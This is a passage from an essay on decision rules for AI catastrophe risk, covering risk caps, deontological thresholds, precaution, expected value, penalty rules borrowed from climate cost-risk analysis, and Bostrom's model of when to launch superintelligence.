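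A developer can always meet a cap on the risk it imposes by building nothing dangerous, since it then imposes almost no risk. This is true even if a rival's racing keeps the world's risk at 12%, so the developer can't argue that the cap has lapsed. A cap on added risk can let the developer join the race if doing so lowers the world's total risk from 12% to 10%, even though that developer may well be the one that causes the catastrophe.

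People who believe in rights have good reason to cap the risk that people may impose on others. *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition* discusses the idea that each of us has a right that others not expose us to a risk of harm above some threshold. Without a threshold, your neighbour would violate your rights by making toast, since toasters very occasionally start fires. With a threshold, your neighbour may make toast but may not play Russian roulette with you. You hold this right against each developer separately, so a developer can't excuse its own violation by pointing to its rival's.

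The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) describes a related view, on which each person must keep their own conduct moral. Rawling explains in *Deontology* that someone who holds such a view may refuse to kill an innocent person even to prevent many more killings by others. If every developer kept to this cap, there would be no race, so two developers like those in the example would face a 0.5% risk instead of 10%.

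The obvious objection is that a right meant to protect people could stop the developer from making them safer. If the risk of extinction is 12% when the developer refuses to build and 10% when it builds, refusing adds 160 million expected deaths. The developer would avoid blame for its own actions by leaving everyone else in more danger. Anyone who believed these numbers and knew that the rival would race would want this developer to race too, because that would lower their own chance of dying.

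This objection is powerful if the numbers are right. But the people at risk have only the developer's word for those numbers, and they would much rather both developers paused. They can reasonably object to a company that offers them a 10% risk instead of 12% when it has done little to get the risk down to 0.5%.

A cap on the world's risk makes more sense for those whose job is to protect others. Everyone has a duty not to drown swimmers, but a lifeguard also has a duty to rescue them. Likewise, a government wouldn't be doing its job if it kept its own laboratories shut while companies on its territory built something that could kill everyone. Nobody gave an AI company the job of protecting humanity by building the dangerous system first. It therefore seems reasonable to hold companies to a cap on the risk they impose, and governments to both that cap and a cap on the world's risk. A government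 that pauses may easily meet the cap on imposed risk but still exceed the cap on the world's risk, since most of the remaining 5% could come from other people's secret projects.

### Small risks that add up

Any limit on imposed risk must be above zero. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, points out that almost every act has some tiny chance of breaking almost any moral rule, so a ban on all such risk would forbid nearly everything. The limit must also be below certainty, because a ban that applied only when the harm was certain would forbid almost nothing. Any threshold between the two creates a puzzle.

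*Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (Jackson and Smith, 2006) raised this problem with a case that *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists* (Tarsney, 2018) retells. Two skiers are heading down a mountain on different paths, and each is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. You can save each group only by shooting the skier who endangers it. You may kill a skier who is doing this on purpose, but you must never kill an innocent one, and you can't tell which they are. Suppose the rule lets you shoot if the chance of innocence is at most 10%, and each skier is 9% likely to be innocent. You may shoot either one, but shooting both is forbidden because the chance of killing at least one innocent person would be about 17%.

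AI companies train one model after another, so they face the same problem. If two training runs each carry an independent 0.6% risk of catastrophe, each satisfies a 1% cap, but their combined risk of about 1.2% exceeds it. A hundred such runs would carry a combined risk of about 45%.

Aboodi, Borer and Enoch answer in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty, a reply to Jackson and Smith* (2008) that the threshold should depend on what each individual can object to. Neither skier faces more than a 9% risk of being wrongly killed, so neither can object, and you may shoot both. But Huemer notes that this answer fails when the same person bears both risks. Extinction would kill the same people whichever training run caused it, so each of us can object to the total risk.

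Limits on individual risk can also be insensitive to the number of victims. Huemer imagines a soldier who can end a war by shooting one man with a 10.1% chance of being innocent, or by letting a computer choose one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million innocent people. A 10% limit on the risk to each person rules out shooting the man but allows destroying a city, because no inhabitant faces more than a 10% risk.

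Tarsney would assess each choice separately, even if someone carries out several choices with one movement. He accepts the awkward consequence that you may shoot both skiers with a single bullet, but only if you could also have shot them one at a time. He also offers a reason for having a threshold, which in the simplest cases requires you to take an available safe option whenever the alternative is at least 50% likely to break an absolute rule. Tarsney allows that graver wrongs may call for stricter limits, and extinction surely does, since a 50% threshold could permit a 49% risk of it.

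We could instead cap the total risk from the whole series. Huemer objects that any sensible cap of this kind would rule out criminal trials, because even very careful courts will almost certainly punish some innocent person over millions of cases. He is right about trials, but most people accept a justice system that occasionally convicts the innocent. Nobody should accept a series of training runs that will almost certainly end in extinction, so we should limit the total risk from AI training even if we shouldn't limit it for trials.

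A cap on total risk has to specify whose acts it covers. If each company has its own allowance, a company that has used up its 1% could obtain another by splitting in two. If all companies share one allowance, others may have used it up before a newcomer starts. This seems unfair to the newcomer, but it can still comply by not building, and the people at risk have no reason to care which company would push the total over the limit.

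### When enough is at stake

A developer can argue that keeping a cap on imposed risk would be disastrous, but not that it is unable to keep it. Threshold deontology allows this argument because it holds that a moral duty applies only until the consequences of obeying it become bad enough, much as the safe minimum standard for species applies until its cost becomes unacceptable. For instance, you may not torture an innocent person to save two others, but you might be allowed to do so to save a thousand.

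A threshold as low as a thousand lives would be useless when extinction is at stake. Reducing the chance of extinction by one in eight million saves a thousand lives in expectation, so a developer could build whenever it thought that building would reduce the chance by that much, and almost any company could persuade itself of this.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes a sliding scale, on which a more serious wrong needs a stronger justification. Suppose two racing developers are equally likely to cause the catastrophe, so each accounts for half of the 10% risk. By joining the race, a developer cuts the risk from its rival from 12% to 5% and creates a 5% risk of its own. This looks rather like killing five people to save seven. Most deontologists think a surgeon may not kill one healthy patient to save five others with the organs, even though that ratio is much better.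 The comparison isn't perfect, because the healthy patient only loses, whereas everyone's total risk falls when the second developer races. But it shows how much risk the developer would create for a fairly small reduction.

Nobody has a good account of where the threshold should be, and any threshold can encourage bad behaviour just below it. Suppose you may kill an innocent person only if it saves at least a thousand lives, and 999 people are in danger. You could make the killing permissible by putting one more person in danger. Similarly, a developer that is not quite entitled to race could make pausing more dangerous by provoking its rival or hiring away the rival's safety staff.

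### A developer that helped start the race

Suppose the developer began racing first, and its rival started only in response. The developer now says it would like to pause, but that pausing would raise the risk of catastrophe from 10% to 12%. Even if this is true, it is hard to accept as an excuse.

Philosophers have studied a simpler case, in which a man makes two promises that he knows he can't both keep. Alan Donagan accepts that the man may be unable to avoid doing wrong, but doesn't see this as a flaw in morality, since the man's own wrongdoing caused the conflict. Thomas Hill thinks there must still be moral guidance for the man. In his view, each of us should decide conscientiously "at every new moment of moral deliberation" and act rightly from then on.

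Hill seems right about the choice if the aim is to keep the world's risk as low as possible. The developer's past doesn't make pausing any safer, and if racing really is two points safer, insisting on a pause as punishment would expose everyone to more danger. But Donagan's view explains why the developer has no excuse. The developer could have met the cap when both developers could still pause, and it had a duty to do so. Pausing became dangerous because the developer broke that duty.

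The developer therefore owes more than a company that joined an existing race. It ought to help end the race and bear more of the burden of doing so, for example by opening its laboratories to inspectors first and paying for the checks that would let both sides stop. If it does none of this and keeps saying that stopping would be dangerous, we have reason to doubt that it wants to stop.

If starting a race earns a company the right to continue, companies still have a reason to start races. A rule that denied them this right might deter them, but if a company started a race anyway, enforcing the rule would raise the risk from 10% to 12%. A government can partly avoid this choice by announcing in advance that it will take over the project of any company that starts a race, along with the profits. If racing were the safer course by then, the work could continue under different control, and the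 company would gain nothing from having started the race.

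## Whether the decision returns to expected value

A government or company that breaks its cap may owe the public honesty, inspections or safety work, but it still has to choose a path. Many people would say that it must now weigh the risks against the benefits, as if nobody had ever proposed a cap. Their argument has four premises:

1. When no option meets the cap, the cap ranks none of them above another.
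2. The government has to take one of them.
3. To choose sensibly it must rank them, which means weighing risk against benefit.
4. Weighing risk against benefit means calculating expected value.

If all four premises are true, the decision returns to expected value. The premise that the government must take some path is hard to deny, since doing nothing amounts to choosing the status quo. The other three need closer examination.

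### Precaution that forbids everything

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the best-known complaint about rules that fail to rank the options. *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) rejects the strong form of the precautionary principle, which requires regulators to control an activity even if nobody can show that it is likely to do significant harm. Sunstein's objection is that "it leads in no direction at all", because both regulation and inaction create risks. A regulator who bans a new drug, for example, may leave patients to die of the disease it treats. The principle therefore forbids banning the drug, allowing it, and everything in between.

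Sunstein is right about a rule that forbids any step that might do harm, which is in effect a cap of zero. But a 10% cap in the running example rules out race and permits the other two paths, so his objection applies only to caps below the risk of the safest option. Sunstein also grants in *Paralyzing Principle* that precaution can work as a kind of insurance and draw attention to neglected problems.

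Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, thinks earlier writers had not answered this objection properly. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes it as a dilemma in which a weak version of the principle is vacuous and a strong version refutes itself. Steel answers by requiring consistency, meaning that a version of the principle must not forbid the precaution it recommends. Among the precautions that pass this test, he prefers those with less serious side effects.

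If supporters of a 1% cap use it to argue for a pause, the cap fails Steel's test because it forbids the pause too. A 5% cap passes, but so does a 6% cap, which also permits the status quo. Consistency alone therefore doesn't determine which cap the government should fall back on. If the government chooses the strictest cap that permits at least one path, it will take the lowest-risk path without calculating an expected value. An infeasible cap does need a second rule, as Sunstein's charge implies, but that rule could be another form of precaution.

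### Ranking without weighing

The lexicographic rule ranks options without weighing risk against benefit, since it selects pause however large the benefits of status quo are.

Someone could reply that this is still weighing, with an infinite weight on risk. But if "weighing" covers every possible ranking, it no longer means calculating expected value, because no finite loss from catastrophe reproduces the lexicographic rule on every list of options. The argument relies on a narrow sense of "weighing" in its last premise and a broad sense in the premise before it.

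A rule can weigh risk against benefit without using expected value, which gives the same weight to every percentage point of risk. A government could instead treat each further point as worse than the one before, so that going from 5% to 6% counted for more than going from 1% to 2%. This would still be weighing in the ordinary sense, and many people would find it reasonable.

So the argument doesn't prove its conclusion. A better case for expected value is that its rivals have awkward consequences. The lexicographic rule requires giving up any benefit to avoid even a hundredth of a percentage point of risk, and rules that penalize each additional percentage point of risk more heavily than the last can lead a government to refuse free information, as an example below shows. Expected value avoids both problems, but it requires someone to say how bad a catastrophe would be.

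### How bad a catastrophe has to be

Write L for the loss from a catastrophe, in the same units as the benefits. The expected value of option a is then:

$$V(a) = (1-p(a))\,b(a) - p(a)\,L$$

In the running example, race has 10.4 units more expected benefit than status quo and 14 percentage points more risk. It stays ahead until L reaches about 74, where 0.14 × L equals 10.4. Status quo stays ahead of pause until L reaches 2,810, as calculated earlier.

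| Loss from catastrophe, L | Selected | Risk accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Below about 74 | Race | 20% |
| From about 74 to 2,810 | Status quo | 6% |
| Above 2,810 | Pause | 5% |

The status quo brings 40 units if all goes well. Racing makes sense only for someone who thinks a catastrophe is less than about twice as bad as that success is good, and pausing makes sense for someone who thinks it is more than 70 times as bad.

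L can also stand for the future that a catastrophe would destroy. Suppose every path that avoids catastrophe leads to a long human future worth V, on top of the benefits already listed. Then:

$$(1-p)(b+V) = (1-p)\,b - pV + V$$

The final V is the same for every option, so the options rank as they would if L = V. People who care about all future generations will probably set V far above 2,810, in which case pause has the highest expected value and is also the option the lexicographic rule selects.

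For everyone else, status quo is the best choice over a wide enough range of L that a rough estimate is sufficient. Someone who puts L at 100 and someone who puts it at 2,500 would both choose it. The result is also less sensitive to the risk estimates than the lexicographic rule is. With L at 1,000, status quo remains the best choice unless its own risk rises above 7.7% or the risk of a pause falls below 3.2%. The choice is harder for a person who can't settle on a value for L, because the largest values dominate the average. Someone who thinks L is equally likely to be 100 or 10,000 has an average of 5,050, which favors a pause.

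### A stricter cap and a riskier choice

Suppose the government sets L at 1,000 and uses expected value only when no option meets its cap. Under a 5% cap, pause is the only permitted option, and the government accepts a 5% risk. Under a 4% cap, nothing is permitted, so it turns to expected value:

| Option | Expected benefit | Expected loss | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | 9.5 | 50 | −40.5 |
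| Status quo | 37.6 | 60 | −22.4 |
| Race | 48.0 | 200 | −152.0 |

The government selects the status quo and accepts a 6% risk, so tightening the cap from 5% to 4% has made the world less safe.

The numbers in this example aren't unusual. When the cap equals the lowest available risk, the government has to take the safest path. When the cap is slightly lower, no path meets it, so the government falls back on expected value and takes the path with the highest. If that is also the safest path, the fallback is unnecessary, since the government could have used the lexicographic rule, which has no jump at this point. If it is any other path, the fallback is perverse, because a stricter cap has led to a riskier choice.

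A supporter of the switch might compare the cap to a promise, which binds people only while they can keep it. Threshold deontology also lets a duty lapse when the stakes are high enough. But the stakes, dangers and options are the same under a 5% cap as under a 4.99% cap. *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* raises problems for precaution as a partial decision rule, one that applies only in certain situations. A cap that gives way to expected value is also a partial rule, and its problem arises at the point where it gives way.

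The government could avoid the jump by always using expected value. With L at 1,000, it would choose the status quo regardless of any proposed cap. This is consistent, but people who wanted a cap wanted it to protect them from decisions made this way.

The government could instead choose a value of L that fits its cap. If it insists on a 5% cap, knowing that this means pausing and giving up 28.1 units to avoid one percentage point of risk, it is behaving as though L were at least 2,810. If it then uses 1,000 for the next decision, it has changed its mind about how bad a catastrophe is. With L at 2,810 or more, it would still choose to pause under the 4% cap. Climate economists use roughly this method when they can't meet a temperature target, but they express it as a penalty.

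### Charging for the excess

A penalty rule turns the ban into a charge. The government subtracts k units for each unit of excess, so that an option with risk p above the cap scores:

$$(1-p)\,b - k(p-c)$$

Options at or below the cap pay nothing. If every option is above it, the score can be rearranged:

$$(1-p)\,b - k(p-c) = \big[(1-p)\,b - pk\big] + kc$$

The part in square brackets is the expected value with L = k. The remaining term, kc, is the same for every option, so it can't affect the ranking. Once no option meets the cap, this penalty rule therefore ranks options as expected value does, and the level of the cap makes no difference. With k at 1,000 and a 1% cap, pause scores −30.5, status quo −12.4 and race −142. With a 4% cap, all three scores rise by 30 and status quo still leads pause by 18.1. Two officials who agree on k will rank the options the same way even if one wants a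 1% cap and the other a 4% cap.

The level of the cap matters again when some option meets it, but the charge may be too small to enforce the cap. With k at 1,000 and a 5% cap, the charge takes 10 units from status quo, which still beats pause by 27.6 to 9.5. The government would pause only if k were above 2,810. Under a 5.9% cap, status quo exceeds the cap by only 0.1 percentage points, and k would have to be above 28,100. No single k enforces every cap, because an option can exceed the cap by so little that the charge is trivial. But the charge does remove the perverse jump, since with k at 1,000 the government chooses status quo under both the 5% and 4% caps.

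If people want the level of the cap to keep mattering, they can charge for the square of the excess:

$$(1-p)\,b - k(p-c)^2$$

With k at 50,000, the results are:

| Cap | Pause | Status quo | Race | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −70.5 | −87.4 | −1,757 | Pause |
| 4% | 4.5 | 17.6 | −1,232 | Status quo |

Under the 1% cap, the penalty for status quo is 45 units larger than the penalty for pause, which outweighs status quo's extra benefit of 28.1. Under the 4% cap, the difference is only 15. The choice switches from pause to status quo at a cap of about 2.7%, so a stricter cap leads to a safer choice, as one would hope. The same is true of any penalty that grows at a steady or increasing rate, because lowering the cap then adds at least as much to the riskier option's penalty as to the safer one's. It is not true of a flat penalty for breaking the cap, because when no option complies,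 all three receive the same penalty and race wins on expected benefit.

But the squared charge gives a government a reason to avoid learning more about the risk. Suppose it has only one path left, with a 5% risk. As in the earlier inspection example, this is an average of two cases: a 90% chance that the risk is 0.5%, and a 10% chance that it is 45.5%. Under a 1% cap, the squared charge on 5% is 80 units. If inspectors find out which case is true, the charge will be zero in the good case and about 9,900 in the bad one, for an average of 990. The inspection won't change what the government does or the probability that everyone dies, but it will raise the government's average charge by 910 units.

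The simple charge has a mild version of this fault, because it doesn't apply to the first percentage point of risk. With k at 1,000, the inspection raises the average charge from 40 to 44.5. If the charge starts at zero risk instead of at the cap, the average is 50 with or without the inspection. But the penalty rule is then just expected value, and the cap has no role except perhaps in setting k.

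### How climate economists replaced their cap

The target of a 66% chance of staying below 2 °C is a probability cap, and learning that the climate responds strongly to emissions can make it infeasible. *Climate Targets under Uncertainty* (Schmidt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2011) shows that learning also causes problems when the cap stays feasible. In the paper's example, climate sensitivity is 2, 3 or 4 °C with equal probability, and policymakers accept at most a 50% chance of crossing their temperature limit. A lax policy stays within the limit only if the sensitivity is 2 °C, a moderate policy also does so at 3 °C, and a strict policy does so in all three cases.

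Before anyone knows the sensitivity, the moderate policy is the cheapest that complies, with a one-in-three risk. Once policymakers know the sensitivity, they need the lax, moderate or strict policy, depending on its value. Suppose these cost 1, 2 and 6 units (invented figures). The expected cost is then 3 units with full knowledge, compared with 2 without it. A planner who only wanted to meet the cap at the lowest expected cost would turn down perfect information, even if it were free. If the strict policy is impossible, a planner who learns that it is needed cannot comply.

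A planner could cap only the average risk across everything they might learn. They could then let emissions run freely in the 4 °C case, because staying below the limit in the other two cases keeps the average at one in three. Schmidt and colleagues find this recommendation questionable. If the planner learns that the danger is severe, the fact that better news would have meant zero risk is no reason to stop cutting emissions.

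They conclude that a fixed cap doesn't suit a problem in which people expect to learn a lot, and they propose cost-risk analysis instead. In the first version, the planner minimises:

$$w \times \text{cost} + \text{probability of crossing the limit}$$

The weight w is the number of percentage points of extra risk that the planner would accept to reduce cost by one unit. Trading risk against cost this way is a form of expected value, so free information can never make the planner worse off by the planner's own standard, and there is always a best policy.

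The charge for crossing the limit was a flat fine, which is why the best policy in this model could be to give up on the climate altogether. Neubersch and colleagues therefore charge for every degree above 2 °C in every year. Their planner maximises:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \big(U_t - \beta\,\max\{T_t - 2,\,0\}\big)\,e^{-\delta t}\right]$$

U is the welfare people get from consumption in year t, T is the warming in that year, β is the charge per degree, and δ is the rate at which the planner discounts the future. 𝔼 is the average over all possible values of climate sensitivity. Held (2020) explains in *Cost Risk Analysis* that the charge must grow with warming at a steady or increasing rate so that the planner never gives up, however much emission cuts cost. A charge that grows at a steady rate is the mildest that meets this condition.

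The value of β comes from the old cap. Neubersch and colleagues run their model of the economy and climate as if nobody would learn anything more, and adjust β until the best path has a 66% chance of staying below 2 °C. They then use that β in every other situation, including those in which no policy could meet the target. The cap no longer rules out any policy, but it determines how heavily warming counts against a policy. With this β, learning the true climate sensitivity in 2015 instead of 2075 would be worth between 0.15% and 0.66% of consumption every year, and could cut the expected cost of reducing emissions by about a third.

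Held, Neubersch and Roth (2020), in *Evaluating Delayed Climate Policy by Cost-Risk Analysis*, use the method to ask what a supporter of the 2 °C target should do once the target is out of reach. They compare climate policies that start at different dates, and express each total loss as an equivalent permanent cut in consumption. The loss is 3.55% for a policy that starts in 2010, 4.13% for one that starts in 2020, and 7.25% for one that starts in 2050. The part that comes from the cost of cutting emissions falls from 1.49% to 0.36%, because a late policy cuts less in total, so a decision maker who looked only at those costs would see a reason to wait. The total still rises because the charge for warming grows by more than those costs fall.

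For any start after 2020, the best policy is to cut emissions as fast as the model allows, by 13.3% a year. So even after the planner replaced the cap with a form of expected value, the recommendation was still to stay as close to the old target as possible. This is because the calibration puts a high price on warming when the target is demanding, and at that price every available cut is worth making. With a looser target of 3 °C, the price is lower, and even a 40-year delay raises total emissions by less than 5%. Technologies that remove carbon from the air might have made late starts less costly, but the model leaves them out.

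Applying this to AI would mean inferring L from a cap that people accepted when they could meet it. Emissions can vary smoothly, so the 66% target fixes a single value of β, but a short list of AI options gives only a range for L. The invented option from the start, dismantling the world's large data centres, had a 0.5% risk and a benefit of 1. Someone who would really choose it to keep a 1% cap must put L above about 670, since otherwise status quo would be worth the extra risk. If that option is removed, the cap becomes infeasible. An L above 670 is then compatible with pause, but also with status quo, which has the highest expected value up to an L of 2,810. A sincere supporter of a 1% cap can therefore consistently choose a path with a 6% risk.

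There is also no accepted cap on AI risk. Governments agreed on the 2 °C limit for warming after long negotiations, and economists can estimate the cost of meeting it. Held cites a UN climate panel figure of 0.06 percentage points of annual growth. People who say that a 1% risk of extinction is intolerable have mostly not had to say what they would give up to avoid it.

Held has found a problem with the calibration. Some estimates of climate sensitivity give extreme values enough probability to make the expected charge for one more tonne of emissions infinite, unless β is zero. The calibration therefore pushes β towards zero. If scientists later rule out the extreme values, that good news alone will lead a planner who keeps the old β to stop cutting emissions. Held suggests that the planner should stop counting extra degrees beyond some very high temperature, because one more degree wouldn't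 matter on a planet as hot as Venus. People who value humanity's future could face the same difficulty if their estimates of L have no upper limit. If the average L is infinite, expected value can't rank the paths, just as it couldn't rank the climbers' plans for Everest.

### Bostrom's model of when to launch

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* shows what happens when someone applies expected value to superintelligence without any cap. He counts only the life expectancy of people alive today. They have about 40 years left on average. If a successful superintelligence held everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, they would have about 1,400. Launching at once therefore raises life expectancy if:

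$$(1-x) \times 1400 > 40$$

Here x is the probability that the launch kills everyone. The condition holds for any x below about 97%, or below 33% if superintelligence would add only 20 years to people's lives.

These are limits for a choice between launching now and never launching. When people can also wait, the model is much more cautious. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40), m₁ the rate after a successful one (1/1,400), and r the rate at which safety research reduces the risk of launching. From Bostrom's formula for the best delay, one can work out the risk at which it is best to launch:

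$$p^* = \frac{m_0 - m_1}{m_0 + r}$$

In the model, people should wait while the risk is above p* and launch once it falls to p*. So the model has its own cap on risk, which depends on how fast safety research is progressing. The delays below are from Bostrom's results.

| Yearly fall in launch risk | Launch when risk reaches | Delay if risk is now 20% | Delay if risk is now 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
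| 1% | 69% | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.9 years |

In the model, waiting until the risk is low is worthwhile only when research is quick, because otherwise too many people would die of old age before the risk fell.

In this model people can always meet a cap on the launch risk, by waiting or by never launching, so Bostrom objects to strict caps because meeting them would lose too many years of life. Suppose the risk is 20% now and falls by a tenth each year. Getting it down to 1% would take 28 years, and by then about half of the people alive today would have died. On average, people alive today could expect about 700 more years of life, compared with 1,120 if the launch came after eight months.

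Bostrom then adds that discounting the future usually lengthens the delay, while a better quality of life after the launch shortens it. Most importantly for policy, he expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have a system capable of becoming superintelligent, because they can then test that system directly. That favours getting to that point quickly and pausing there, typically for months or a few years, before full deployment. He warns that a badly run pause could backfire, for example by moving the work into military programmes or by becoming a permanent ban, and he says that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

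Nearly all of these results depend on counting only people who are alive now. If the aim were instead to maximise humanity's chance of survival, deaths from old age would drop out of the calculation. With a background extinction risk of 0.2% a year until the launch and none afterwards, m₀ would be 0.002 and m₁ zero. If research cuts the launch risk by a tenth each year, p* then falls from 19% to 1.9%, and the wait when starting from a 20% risk grows from eight months to about 22 years. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, which also balances the danger of waiting against the danger of launching, found that risks of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity. It adds that selfish actors should accept higher risks.

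So expected value can support a policy close to a strict cap or one close to a race, depending on whose lives count. Critics of the paper focused on this. One commenter argued that the choice of ethical framework determines the answer in advance, and that people alive today do care about what happens to humanity after them. Bostrom replied that he doesn't think the paper's framework is correct all things considered. He treats it as one voice in a "moral parliament", and thinks it is useful to know what each voice implies. He also thinks that governments give far more weight to current citizens than to people who might live in the distant future. That seems true, but a government can care much less about future people without being indifferent to extinction.

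Other commenters pointed out that failure could be worse than death if it left most people in permanent servitude to an AI's owners. This lowers the acceptable risk. If one failure in ten gave people 1,400 years as bad as the successful years would be good, the 97% limit would fall only to 88%, though much worse fates would lower it further.

Another complaint was that the paper treats medical progress without superintelligence as a side issue. Bostrom agrees that better longevity medicine would justify waiting longer. He calculates that if doctors could soon slow ageing by 90%, fifty more years of safety research would mean about as many deaths among people alive today as a wait of less than ten years does now.

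Haggstrom objects that the model doesn't account for consent. He doubts that many people would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in return for living to 1,000, and he thinks developers should get the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population before building superintelligence. He concedes that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban.

People's interests differ in the model, which is a reason to ask them. If safety research cuts the risk by a tenth each year, someone with 60 years left to live should want to launch once the risk falls to 13%, while someone with eight years left should already want to launch at 54%. Averaging over the population hides this conflict, and a launch at 19% would expose the younger person to more risk than is good for her so that older people could live.
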